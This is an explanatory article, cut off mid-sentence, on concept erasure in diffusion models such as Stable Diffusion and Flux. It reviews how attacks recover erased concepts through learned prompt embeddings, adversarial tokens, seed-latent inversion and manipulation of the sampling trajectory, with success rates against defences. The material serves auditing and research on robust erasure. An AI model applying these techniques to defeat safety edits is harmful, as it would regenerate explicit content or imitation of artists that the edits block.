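# Reawakening erased concepts in diffusion models through latent states and sampling trajectories, and how such attacks are evaluated

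## What is concept erasure, and what controls the image a diffusion model makes?

Concept erasure means changing a trained text-to-image model so that it stops producing a chosen concept (an object, an artistic style, a person, a kind of content) while keeping its other abilities. The model is usually a diffusion model, a neural network that makes a picture by gradually removing noise from a field of random numbers. After churches are erased, for example, the prompt "a photo of a church" should produce a meadow or a plain house, while "a photo of a castle" should still produce a castle. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly recovered erased concepts from edited models. They first used odd prompts. Some later work leaves the prompt empty and instead changes the starting noise, the half-finished image or the network's internal values. Such a recovery does not necessarily prove that the model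 kept the concept, because a strong enough search can supply the picture from outside the model.

In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) argued for erasing concepts mainly to prevent sexually explicit images and the imitation of working artists. Several artists had already sued the makers of Stable Diffusion, the openly available model used in most of this research. Likenesses of real people are another common target. Stable Diffusion first came with a filter that blocked unsafe images, but anyone with the code could switch it off. For version 2.0, the developers removed explicit images from the training data and trained a new model, which took 150,000 GPU-hours, but some explicit content remained. On 4,703 test prompts, a nudity detector flagged 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. Editing a finished model takes far less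 computation than training a new one, and it changes the weights (the numbers set by training), so a user cannot simply switch the change off.

### How noise becomes a picture

Stable Diffusion does not work on pixels. An encoder compresses an image into a *latent*, a much smaller block of numbers $z_0$, and a decoder turns latents back into images. During training the developers spoil latents with noise, and the network learns to identify the noise. In the notation of Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TINA+*, the latent at noise level $t$ is

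$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a block of independent Gaussian random numbers, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a fixed schedule that starts at 1 for a clean latent ($t=0$) and falls towards 0 at the noisy end ($t=T$). The network $\epsilon_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, receives the noisy latent, the noise level and a text condition $c$. Training minimises its average squared error in predicting the noise:

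$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\big\|_2^2 .$$

Generation runs the other way. It starts from a *seed latent* $z_T$ of pure noise and passes through a sequence of ever cleaner latents, the *sampling trajectory*, to $z_0$. "Early steps" are therefore the noisy ones, although their $t$ is largest. A common sampling rule, DDIM (short for denoising diffusion implicit models), makes each step in two moves. It guesses the clean latent by taking away the predicted noise, $\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$,

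$$\hat z_0=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\Big(z_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\hat\epsilon\Big),$$

and then puts the same predicted noise back at the next lower level:

$$z_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat\epsilon.$$

For example, if one entry of a latent is 1.1, $\bar\alpha_t=0.64$, and the network predicts noise of 0.5 there, the clean guess is $(1.1-0.6\times0.5)/0.8=1.0$. With $\bar\alpha_{t-1}=0.81$, the next value is about 1.12. If the network had predicted 0.7 instead, the guess would have been 0.85 and the next value 1.07. The difference is small, but the new value becomes part of the network's input at the next step, and a typical run has dozens of steps.

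DDIM adds no new randomness during sampling, so the seed latent determines the image when the weights and prompt are fixed. This also makes it reasonable to try *inversion*, which means working backwards from an image to a seed latent that regenerates it.

The prompt influences the image through *cross-attention*, which *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) describes as the mechanism that gives words their visual meaning. A text encoder turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into an embedding, a vector $c_i$. In the denoising network, two matrices convert that embedding into a key, $k_i=W_kc_i$, and a value, $v_i=W_vc_i$. The network compares a query from each region of the image with all the keys, then mixes the values into that region, weighting each by how well its key matches the query. For example, the query from a patch that is turning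 into fur matches the key for "cat", so the patch receives more of the value for "cat".

Samplers then exaggerate the prompt's influence by *classifier-free guidance*. At every step the network runs twice, once with the prompt and once with the null text $\varnothing$ (an empty prompt), and the sampler uses

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)+w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big],\qquad w>1.$$

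The term in brackets is the change that the word "cat" makes to the prediction. Xiang and colleagues use a scale of $w=7.5$, so the sampler multiplies this change by 7.5.

Newer models such as Flux belong to a family known as flow-matching models, and their networks predict a velocity where Stable Diffusion's predicts noise. Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Revoking Amnesia*, split each step into two parts: the network reads the latent $x_t$ and gives a velocity $v$, the direction and speed at which that latent should move, and a deterministic sampler then carries out the move. Training fits $v$ to a target field $u_t$ that carries noise to data, again by squared error:

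$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{FM}}=\mathbb E\,\|v(x_t,c,t)-u_t(x_t\mid x_0)\|^2.$$

The simplest sampler, Euler's method, multiplies the velocity by a step length and adds the result to the latent. Gao and colleagues take 28 such steps with the public model Flux.1 [dev]. Much as in DDIM, a network receives the current latent and outputs a direction, and a fixed formula moves the latent along it.

### How researchers erase a concept

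Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method that Gandikota and colleagues introduced in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, fine-tunes the denoising network, which means training it a little further on a narrow task. The aim is to make an image less likely the more strongly the original model would label it with the concept $c$:

$$P_\theta(x)\propto\frac{P_{\theta_0}(x)}{P_{\theta_0}(c\mid x)^{\eta}} .$$

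Here $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights, $\theta$ for the new ones, and $\eta$ for the strength of the erasure. If $c$ is "Van Gogh", a swirling night sky loses probability relative to a photograph of a bus. Bayes' rule, together with the known link between noise predictions and gradients of log-probability, turns this ratio into a target for the network's output. The training objective is the squared distance from that target:

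$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{ESD}}=\mathbb E\Big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\Big(\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,\varnothing)-\eta\big[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big]\Big)\Big\|_2^2 .$$

The inner expression is the guidance formula with a negative scale. When a user types "Van Gogh", the erased model predicts, before any guidance is applied, what the original would have predicted under guidance away from Van Gogh. Training requires no collected images, because a frozen copy of the original model supplies the targets, and 1,000 small updates are enough. The loss sets a target only for the prediction given $c$, not for the prediction under the null text.

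The effect of ESD depends on which weights are trained. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, so it removes Van Gogh's style when the prompt names him and leaves other painters' styles nearly intact. ESD-u changes everything except cross-attention. It acts even when the prompt never mentions the concept, and in the Van Gogh test it also removed some of his style from images in other artists' styles. Its inventors therefore recommend it for erasing nudity and objects. *FlowErase-RL* (2026), which extends erasure to flow-matching models, still uses ESD as a baseline.

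Unified Concept Editing (UCE) does no training at all. It rewrites the matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$ by solving a least-squares problem. To erase Van Gogh, the editor takes the embedding $c_i$ of his name, chooses a bland substitute $c_*$ such as "art", and sets the desired output to $v_i^*=W^{\mathrm{old}}c_*$. With $E$ the set of concepts to edit and $P$ the set to preserve, the new matrix minimises

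$$\sum_{c_j\in P}\big\|(W-W^{\mathrm{old}})\,c_j\big\|^2+\sum_{c_i\in E}\big\|Wc_i-v_i^*\big\|^2 ,$$

and the minimum has an exact formula:

$$W=\Big(\sum_{c_i\in E}v_i^*c_i^{\top}+\sum_{c_j\in P}W^{\mathrm{old}}c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{c_i\in E}c_ic_i^{\top}+\sum_{c_j\in P}c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}.$$

The calculation takes under a minute. Afterwards, the name "Van Gogh" affects the image roughly as the word "art" did before. Gandikota and colleagues erased 100 artists at once with little loss of image quality, but at 500 the quality worsened sharply. FID, a distance between generated and real images for which lower is better, went from about 15 to 72. Other closed-form methods can make more edits at once, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) lists one, EMCID, that makes more than 1,000. It is less clear how well the approach suits newer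 architectures. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), UCE applies to any model with linear cross-attention projections, but Gao and colleagues left it out of their Flux experiments because it distorted the images too much.

Both ESD and UCE start from the concept's name and a few related phrases. Adversarially trained erasure adds an opponent that hunts for other phrases. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, set up their method, AdvUnlearn, as two nested problems:

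$$\min_\theta\ \ell_{\mathrm u}(\theta,c^*)\quad\text{where}\quad c^*=\arg\min_{\|c'-c_{\mathrm e}\|_0\le k}\ \ell_{\mathrm{atk}}(\theta,c').$$

The inner search changes up to $k$ tokens in a prompt for the erased concept $c_{\mathrm e}$ so that the current model's predictions match the original model's as closely as possible. The outer step then applies an ESD-style loss to the altered prompt, and the two steps alternate. Used alone, this procedure made ordinary images worse (FID rose from 18.2 to 26.5 in one test), so the team added a penalty for drifting from the original model on 243 everyday prompts. They also edited the text encoder instead of the denoising network, which keeps its original weights. This worked better, and retraining only the encoder's first layer was enough for objects and styles.

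*STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) works in two stages. The first alternates between erasing the concept and attacking the result, and collects every embedding that brings the concept back. This badly damages the model, so the second stage returns to the original weights and erases once, steering away from all the collected embeddings and towards "anchor" concepts that protect normal output.

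Some defences leave the weights alone and alter the guidance while an image forms. Others suppress particular features inside the network.

### Where an attacker or an auditor can intervene

The sampling formulas contain several quantities that someone could change to bring back an erased concept. That person may be an attacker who wants the image or an auditor checking whether the erasure worked.

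| Point of intervention | What changes | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The words of the prompt, or embeddings that no real word produces | For words, only the ability to submit prompts; for embeddings and gradient-guided word searches, the model's internals |
| Seed latent | The noise $z_T$ from which generation starts | Control of the starting noise; searching for a suitable one by inversion also needs the network's predictions, and often gradients |
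| Intermediate latents | Some $z_t$ part of the way along the trajectory | Control of the sampler, so that generation can start or resume at a chosen step |
| Predicted direction | The noise $\epsilon_\theta$ or velocity $v$ at each step | Ability to read and replace the network's output during sampling |
| Activations | Values passing between the network's layers | Ability to read and overwrite those layers as the model runs |
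| Weights | The model itself | The weights and the means to retrain them |

*Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Mansi, Marzari and Leofante, 2026) distinguishes black-box attackers, who prepare prompts without access to the erased model's internals, from white-box attackers, who optimise against its weights. A customer of a hosted image service normally has only black-box access. Anyone who has downloaded an open model has access to everything listed in the table, as does a developer checking a model before release.

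Retraining a model's weights on enough example pictures will teach it a concept whether or not it knew the concept before. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024) therefore forbid retraining in their rules for a fair attack, set out in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models*. The same rules allow the attacker a few example images. Pictures of the missing concept are a separate resource from access to the model, so it matters for every attack whether the attacker has them.

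### Text-based attacks and the defences that answered them

The abstract of the 2023 ESD paper claimed that its erasure "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights", which was shown to be false by the end of that year. The body of the paper claimed only that the erasure could not *easily* be circumvented.

Pham and colleagues called their attack Concept Inversion. They froze the erased model, took a handful of pictures of, say, a church, and introduced a made-up word whose embedding $v$ they could adjust. They then looked for the embedding with which the erased model best removed noise from those pictures:

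$$v^*=\arg\min_v\ \mathbb E\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,v)\big\|_2^2 .$$

Adding the made-up word to an ordinary prompt made the model generate churches again. After ESD had erased churches, a standard image classifier found one in 0.8% of 500 images for the plain prompt and in 87.4% for the learned word. Across ten object classes, the average detection rate rose from 0.2% to 60.1% for ESD and from 2.9% to 59.4% for UCE. Results varied by object (golf balls under ESD reached only 28.6%), but the attack worked to some degree on all seven erasure methods tested. Pham and colleagues concluded that erasure was acting as a kind of input filter on known phrases. However, they had fitted the embedding to pictures of churches, so the embedding itself may have supplied some of the information needed to draw one.

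That objection has less force when the attacker may use only real tokens, and only a few of them. UnlearnDiffAtk, by Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *To Generate or Not?*, puts three tokens in front of the prompt, or five in the case of longer prompts about harmful content. It relies on the fact that a diffusion model doubles as a classifier, since the network removes noise from a picture of a church with less error when the prompt fits the picture. The attack takes a target image $x_{\mathrm{tgt}}$, adds noise to it, and searches for the prompt $c'$ with the smallest error:

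$$\min_{c'}\ \mathbb E_{t,\epsilon}\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_{\mathrm{tgt},t}\mid c')\big\|_2^2 .$$

This means the attacker doesn't need a second model. P4D, an attack from around the same time, needs both the original model and the erased one because it tries to match their predictions.

Papers in this field report such results as an *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of attempts in which a classifier, called the detector, finds the erased concept in the generated image. ASR depends on the detector and on how long the attacker searches. The first two columns of figures below come from the UnlearnDiffAtk experiments, which used 50 prompts for each concept, and the last two come from the later AdvUnlearn paper.

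| Erased concept | ESD, no attack | ESD, UnlearnDiffAtk | AdvUnlearn, UnlearnDiffAtk | AdvUnlearn, Concept Inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 14% | 60% | 6% | 36% |
| Tench (a fish) | 2% | 36% | 4% | 24% |
| Parachute | 4% | 54% | 14% | 48% |
| Garbage truck | 2% | 24% | 8% | 44% |
| Van Gogh's style | 2% | 32% | 2% | 28% |

The Van Gogh figure for ESD under attack counts an image only when the style classifier's top prediction is Van Gogh. If Van Gogh can be any of the top three predictions, the rate is 76% with the attack and 16% without it.

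Adversarial training worked against the kinds of attack it had trained on. AdvUnlearn reduced the success rate of added-token attacks to between 2% and 14%, but learned embeddings still succeeded in a quarter to a half of attempts. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the larger search space of continuous embeddings. STEREO targeted this gap, and Srivatsan and colleagues showed that Concept Inversion defeats AdvUnlearn and two other supposedly robust methods, RACE and RECE. *SuMa* (2025), which presents a rival method, provides some confirmation. It reports that Concept Inversion defeats AdvUnlearn and RACE, while STEREO resists it but loses some image quality.

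By 2026, attacks through the text input seemed to be nearly blocked. Xiang and colleagues ran five prompt-based attacks, including UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D, against both AdvUnlearn and STEREO. None had a success rate above 16% on any of four objects or above 2% on Van Gogh's style. In their tests, Concept Inversion recovered the tench in 40% of attempts against ESD but succeeded in 2% against STEREO.

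All of that testing, and all of the training behind the two defences, concerned the first row of the table of interventions. AdvUnlearn's inner search alters prompts, and STEREO's first stage collects embeddings. STEREO aims to minimise a probability that Srivatsan and colleagues define over random draws of the seed latent $z_T$, so it was not designed to stop an attacker who chooses $z_T$ deliberately.

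## Does erasure delete a concept or steer generation away from it?

What an attacker gains by choosing the seed latent depends on whether erasure removed the concept from the model or only stopped the prompt from triggering it. If the model can no longer generate churches, the latent itself must encode the church. The latent has less to do if the model can still generate churches but no longer does so when prompted with the word, because it only has to start sampling on a trajectory that leads to one.

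Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, turn this contrast into two models of erasure. In *guidance-based avoidance*, the concept's name no longer leads to the concept, and the prompt sends generation elsewhere. In *destruction-based removal*, the name keeps its pull, but the concept becomes a less likely output even without a prompt. Bayes' rule shows where each change falls:

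$$\log P(x\mid c)=\log P(x)+\log P(c\mid x)-\log P(c).$$

Here $P(x)$ is the probability that the model generates image $x$ without a prompt, and $P(c\mid x)$ measures how well $x$ fits the prompt $c$. The last term is the same for every image. Avoidance changes $P(c\mid x)$, while removal lowers $P(x)$ for pictures of churches. In classifier-free guidance, the null-text prediction reflects $P(x)$, and the difference between the prompted and null-text predictions reflects $P(c\mid x)$.

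Under avoidance, the word "church" should lose its meaning, so the model should make roughly what it makes for an empty prompt, perhaps a portrait one time and a beach the next. Other ways of getting the model to draw a church should still work. Under removal, the word still steers the model towards churches, but the model gives pictures of them low probability. It should repeatedly produce the nearest thing it can still draw, such as a barn. Other ways of getting a church should mostly fail, and the model may also get worse at drawing related concepts. Removal is a matter of degree, however. Lu and colleagues write only that lowering the unconditional likelihood "potentially" removes the concept entirely.

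The design of some methods partly determines whether they remove a concept or avoid it. AdvUnlearn's preferred version does not change the denoising network, so that network can still draw an erased concept, such as churches, just as well as before. UCE changes only how the prompt's words affect the image. ESD is harder to classify because its stated aim would amount to removal, but its loss constrains only the model's predictions when the prompt names the concept, which favours avoidance. ESD-u also acts when the prompt never mentions the concept, so it could do some of both.

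### What replaces an erased concept

Lu and colleagues looked for the difference in the images that appear when a user asks for the missing concept. They compared ESD with two cruder methods that they expected to be destructive. Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the ordinary training loss, so the model gets worse at removing noise from pictures of the concept. The task-vector method first trains the model to be *better* at the concept, giving weights $\theta_+$, and then moves the original weights $\theta_0$ the opposite way:

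$$\theta=\theta_0-\alpha(\theta_+-\theta_0).$$

In an earlier workshop paper, *Where Do Erased Concepts Go in Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues traced the replacements, using $\alpha=1.75$ for the task vectors. At increasing strengths of erasure, they prompted each model with the concept's name and generated 25 images per concept. They converted the images to vectors with CLIP, a model that places pictures and text in a shared space, and measured how far the average vector had moved from the original model's average and how widely the individual vectors spread around their own average.

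With gradient ascent, the average moved steadily away while the images stayed tightly grouped. For example, after the team erased English springer spaniels this way, one distinctive dog of another kind kept appearing, even under attacks meant to recover the spaniel. The workshop paper calls such a fixed replacement a "memory sink". With both versions of ESD, the images spread out and came to resemble unprompted ones, and strengthening the erasure further changed them little. Task vectors spread the images more than gradient ascent but less than ESD. The final NeurIPS version describes the same contrast, saying that the destructive methods degrade the concept continuously, while ESD switches more suddenly to varied alternatives.

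The workshop team also tested whether the sinks existed before erasure. They took sink images from the edited model, learned an embedding for them in both the original and the edited model, and generated images from the same 100 seeds in each. For the spaniel's sink, the average CLIP distance from the reference images was 2.6 in the original model and 6.8 in the edited one, where lower means more consistent. The original model was also more consistent in two of the other three cases. Lu and colleagues conclude that the sink was probably already a high-likelihood image before erasure. However, as with Concept Inversion, the learned embedding may encode some of the image itself, so the test shows that the original model could generate the sink but is weaker evidence of how readily it did so unprompted.

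The tracing is good evidence that ESD weakens the link between word and picture. It can't show that the model can still draw the picture, since a model that had lost both the link and the ability would also produce varied images. To show that the ability survived, Lu and colleagues recovered concepts from UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u with the original prompt, using partly formed images and extra noise during sampling. They conclude that most existing methods steer generation away from a concept rather than delete it.

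There is less evidence for true removal. After Concept Inversion, the average CLIP similarity between the images and the erased concept was 22.7 for gradient ascent and 25.7 for task vectors, against 28.0 for ESD-u and more than 30 for ESD-x and UCE. But gradient ascent also harmed concepts that it should have preserved, and training for too long can easily ruin the whole model, so some of its resistance may come from general damage. The workshop paper also suggests that methods trained on pictures of a concept may resist attacks better because they don't depend on one particular prompt. The categories also overlap, since a task-vector model can still fill in a recognisable image of the erased concept when most of the picture is supplied.

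### How far the predicted direction turns

Gao and colleagues looked for steering in the velocities themselves. They ran the original Flux.1 [dev] and versions from which they had erased nudity, using the same seeds and prompts, and compared the velocity $v$ predicted by the original with the velocity $\hat v$ predicted by the erased model. Their measure of direction was the cosine similarity,

$$\cos(v,\hat v)=\frac{v\cdot\hat v}{\|v\|\,\|\hat v\|}.$$

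A cosine of 1 means two velocities point the same way, 0 means they are perpendicular, and −1 means they are opposite. The table gives the cosine and the corresponding angle for the erasure methods AC (Ablating Concepts), ESD, and EraseAnything, which was designed for Flux. In the usual numbering of a 28-step run, step 0 is the noisiest and step 27 is the last.

| Step index | AC | ESD | EraseAnything |
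|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 (9°) | 0.85 (32°) | 0.86 (30°) |
| 14 | 0.97 (13°) | 0.82 (34°) | 0.80 (37°) |
| 27 | 0.85 (32°) | 0.52 (59°) | 0.47 (62°) |

At ESD's last step, the cosine between the erased model's velocity and the original's is 0.52, which corresponds to an angle of 59 degrees. For each unit the erased model moves, it goes 0.85 perpendicular to the original direction and 0.52 along it, so it still partly follows the original model. Two random directions in a space with this many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a cosine of 0.52 also indicates a good deal of shared direction.

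The turning increases sharply after step 14. ESD's cosine stays between 0.82 and 0.88 at every reported step up to that point, then drops to 0.60 at step 26 and 0.52 at step 27. The erased models' velocities were also shorter than the original's at every reported step. Gao and colleagues give the absolute difference in length, not the proportion, so it is unclear how much slower the latent moves.

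They infer that erasure reroutes generation without removing information. The cosines support the rerouting, but not the claim that the information remains. Any edit that changes the picture must change the velocity somewhere, and a network that had lost a concept would also predict different velocities when prompted for it. A comparison with a model that had never learned the concept would help distinguish the two cases. The stronger evidence for retained knowledge is that Gao and colleagues restored concepts by adjusting the velocities during sampling.

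A larger angle also doesn't necessarily mean better erasure. Gao and colleagues attribute EraseAnything's performance on Flux to its large deflection. Yet in their own test without an attack, the detector found nudity in 29% of EraseAnything's images, compared with 21% and 15% for two settings of ESD and 44% for the unedited model.

### Switching models during generation

In a different experiment, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) started generation with one model or prompt, switched to another partway through, and checked whether the concept appeared. This experiment, reported in *Whispers in the Noise*, was groundwork for an attack called ConceptAgent.

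| Early steps | Remaining steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, prompted with the concept | No text | The concept remains |
| Erased model | Original model | The concept does not appear |

Sun and colleagues also found that the concept stayed suppressed when the erased model received only limited text guidance in the early steps. They show these outcomes in example images and conclude that erasure mainly disrupts the early steps, when the prompt determines what the picture will contain, and leaves the later steps largely intact.

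Their explanation uses the two terms of the guidance formula. A seed latent contains no picture, so the text term has to supply the content. Later, the null-text prediction can draw on content already in the latent, and the prompt matters less. Their theorem places this shift at the point where one term becomes larger than the other. But a term's size is only a rough guide to its influence, because the null-text prediction has to account for all the noise in the latent, whether or not a picture is forming.

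In the failed rescue, the original model couldn't draw the concept after the erased model had set the layout, although it could certainly generate the concept on its own. A concept's absence from the final image is therefore weak evidence that a network can't produce it from a better starting point. To show that the later steps survived erasure, we need to test whether the *erased* model can finish an image that the original began. Neither row of the table tests this, but Lu and colleagues did so in one of their probes.

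An early effect is compatible with the measurements on Flux, where the deflection is largest at the last step. The cosine compares two outputs at a single step, while switching models shows how a stage affects the final image. A small early deflection can change that image a great deal, since its effects build up.

Accumulated drift could account for much of the late gap. Let $x_t$ be the latent on the original model's path and $\hat x_t$ the latent on the erased model's path. The difference between their velocities has two parts:

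$$v(x_t)-\hat v(\hat x_t)=\underbrace{\big[v(x_t)-v(\hat x_t)\big]}_{\text{drift}}+\underbrace{\big[v(\hat x_t)-\hat v(\hat x_t)\big]}_{\text{edit}}.$$

The drift term compares the original network with itself on two different latents, while the edit term compares the original and edited networks on the same latent. At step 0, both networks receive the same seed latent, so the edit alone causes ESD's 32-degree turn. For later steps, Gao and colleagues do not make clear whether each network followed its own sampling path.

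If each did, drift alone could produce cosines like those in the table. Flux learns roughly straight paths between noise $\epsilon$ and a clean latent $x_0$, along which the velocity towards the picture is $x_0-\epsilon$. Suppose that two runs share their noise but end in unrelated pictures, $x_0$ and $x_0'$, and that pictures and noise have about the same length. Unrelated vectors of this size are nearly perpendicular, which leaves

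$$\cos\approx\frac{\|\epsilon\|^2}{\|x_0\|^2+\|\epsilon\|^2}\approx\frac12 .$$

Real sampling paths curve, and two images generated from the same prompt usually share some features, so the closeness to ESD's 0.52 may be a coincidence. Still, a cosine of about 0.5 late in sampling can occur without the erased network steering at that step.

If both networks received the same latents throughout, there was no drift, but the late cosines would still need careful interpretation. At noise level $\sigma$, which falls from 1 to 0 during sampling, the velocity equals $(x_0-x)/\sigma$. If the networks' predictions of the clean image $x_0$ differ by some amount, their velocities differ by that amount divided by $\sigma$. At $\sigma=0.1$, the velocity gap is ten times the difference in predictions, although only a tenth of the path remains. The late peak is therefore compatible with an erasure that acts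 mostly early in sampling. Drift remains a plausible explanation, but nobody has isolated its effect here. Running both networks on one shared set of latents and reporting the edit term would do so.

### Distances between predicted noises

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, avoid the problem of drift by measuring only at the noisiest step, $T$, on a shared latent. They treat the noise that a model predicts for a word as that word's position, and they compare positions before and after erasure. With $\theta_0$ for the original weights, $\theta$ for the erased ones, and $c_i$ and $c_j$ for two words, their distances are

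$$\begin{aligned}
d_0&=\|\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_T\mid c_i)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_T\mid c_j)\|^2,\\
d_1&=\|\epsilon_{\theta}(z_T\mid c_i)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_T\mid c_j)\|^2,\\
d_2&=\|\epsilon_{\theta}(z_T\mid c_i)-\epsilon_{\theta}(z_T\mid c_j^*)\|^2 .
\end{aligned}$$

$d_0$ measures how close two words are in the original model, and $d_1$ measures how far erasure has moved them. The last distance, $d_2$, is between an ordinary prompt and an adversarial one, $c_j^*$, both in the erased model.

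Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how far successful erasure must move the target word. Suppose that the original model's predictions for the word and for its intended substitute are a distance of 10 apart, and that training brings the erased model's prediction within 3 of the substitute. By the triangle inequality, the new prediction must then be at least 7 from the old one. In their notation,

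$$\|\epsilon_\theta(z_T\mid c_{\mathrm e})-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_T\mid c_{\mathrm e})\|^2\ \ge\ \big(\sqrt{\Delta_T}-\sqrt{\delta}\big)^2,$$

where $\Delta_T$ is the squared distance between word and substitute in the original model and $\delta$ is the remaining training error. The argument needs that error to be small at step $T$ itself, whereas the training loss averages over all steps. And a large shift is what one would expect from either avoidance or removal.

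Comparing related words is more informative. The team erased nudity with ESD and measured five words for it, two of them close together in the original model and three further away. Erasure moved the close pair substantially and the other three only a little. This suggests an edit tied to particular words, but it would also fit a partial deletion, in which the model lost some of what it knew about the concept and kept the rest.

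In the ESD model, $d_2$ was small for all five words, and Li and colleagues attribute the frequent success of adversarial prompts to this closeness. Ordinary prompts produced the concept in 20% of cases and UnlearnDiffAtk's prompts in 76%. But if two prompts with such different results have nearly the same predicted noise at step $T$, that noise is a poor predictor of the final image. Either small differences at the start must grow along the trajectory, or the predictions must diverge at later steps, which these distances don't cover.

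In *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Beerens, Richardson and colleagues (2025) searched much further from the erased word. Their attack, RECORD, starts from random tokens and replaces them one at a time, keeping a change only if it brings the erased model's predictions closer to the original model's predictions for the concept. With 64 tokens to adjust, it raised the detection rate for Van Gogh's style from 3% to 64% against ESD, and from 1% to 33% against AdvUnlearn. When the team adjusted embeddings instead of tokens, they found that any random starting point had an embedding close to it that recovered erased content.

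Beerens and colleagues also compared activations inside the denoising networks and concluded that erasure leaves concepts in the weights but trains models not to generate them. AdvUnlearn leaves concepts in the denoising network by design. For ESD, the prompt results don't rule out partial deletion, because a search with 64 free tokens might assemble Van Gogh's style from brushwork, colours and subjects that the model associates with other words.

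## Can a starting noise be found that regenerates an erased concept?

A search over seed latents can use an empty prompt, so no other words can stand in for the erased concept. The usual search starts with a picture of the erased concept, such as a church, and uses inversion to find a seed latent that makes the erased model regenerate that picture. Three research teams have found such seeds for every erasure method they tested, although not for every picture. It is less clear what the seeds reveal about the model, because a seed latent has as many entries as the compressed picture and could encode much of it.

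### Running the sampler backwards

DDIM inversion undoes the sampler one step at a time. Putting the formula for the clean guess into the formula for the next latent gives

$$z_{t-1}=\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}{\bar\alpha_t}}\Big(z_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\Big)+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c),$$

and solving for the noisier latent gives

$$z_t=C_1z_{t-1}+C_2\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c),$$

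$$C_1=\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}},\qquad C_2=\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}-C_1\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}.$$

$C_1$ shrinks the cleaner latent a little, and $C_2$ sets how much of the predicted noise to add. In the earlier numerical example, the sampler moved the latent from 1.1 to about 1.118 with a predicted noise of 0.5, while $\bar\alpha$ rose from 0.64 to 0.81. Those values give $C_1\approx0.889$ and $C_2\approx0.213$, and $0.889\times1.118+0.213\times0.5$ recovers the original 1.1.

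That calculation borrowed a number that nobody has when starting from the picture. The 0.5 is the network's prediction at $z_t$, and $z_t$ is the unknown. Finding the latent requires the prediction, and finding the prediction requires the latent. Standard DDIM inversion gets around this by running the network on the latent already in hand:

$$z_t\approx C_1z_{t-1}+C_2\,\epsilon_\theta(z_{t-1},t-1,c).$$

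Repeating this from $z_0$ up to $z_T$ yields an approximate seed. The shortcut works well when the prediction hardly changes between neighbouring latents. When it changes more, the error enters the next step's input, so errors can build up over a run, which usually has 50 steps.

The choice of prompt also affects how well inversion works on an erased model. If the prompt names Van Gogh, ESD's training pushes the predictions away from his style during inversion. An empty prompt avoids this, but Xiang and colleagues argue that a meaningful caption keeps the predictions steady from one step to the next, so small errors build up faster without one. In their examples, plain null-text inversion brought back the rough layout of a Van Gogh painting but blurred the brushwork.

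Null text, however, has the advantage that guidance has no effect when the prompt is empty. If a caption is used, guidance multiplies its influence, and any error in that influence, by 7.5. It is therefore not obvious in advance whether inversion should use a caption, and the published experiments have given conflicting results.

### Likely seeds for forgotten pictures

Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* that a properly erased model should have no seed that is both likely under ordinary random sampling and able to produce a good picture of the concept. They examined nine erasure methods, including ESD, UCE and AdvUnlearn, and six concepts: churches, garbage trucks, parachutes, tench, Van Gogh's style and nudity. For each picture, they ran inversion on the erased model to find a seed, generated an image from that seed, and compared it with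 the original. They guided the inversion with captions and used Renoise, which refines the estimate several times at each step.

Their measure of likelihood is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the seed under the standard normal distribution, where a lower value means a more likely seed. For a latent with $k$ entries,

$$\mathrm{NLL}(z)=\tfrac{k}{2}\log(2\pi)+\tfrac12\|z\|^2 .$$

Stable Diffusion's latents have $4\times64\times64=16{,}384$ entries, so random seeds have an NLL of about 23,300, with a standard deviation of about 91. The NLL varies only with the seed's length, which is typically about 128. A seed of all zeros has the lowest possible NLL, about 15,000, but it produces poor images because the network never trained on anything like it.

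Rusanovsky and colleagues therefore used a relative measure. They inverted the set $E$ of pictures showing the erased concept and a reference set $R$ of pictures without it, and compared how far the NLLs of each set lay from those of random noise $\mathcal N$:

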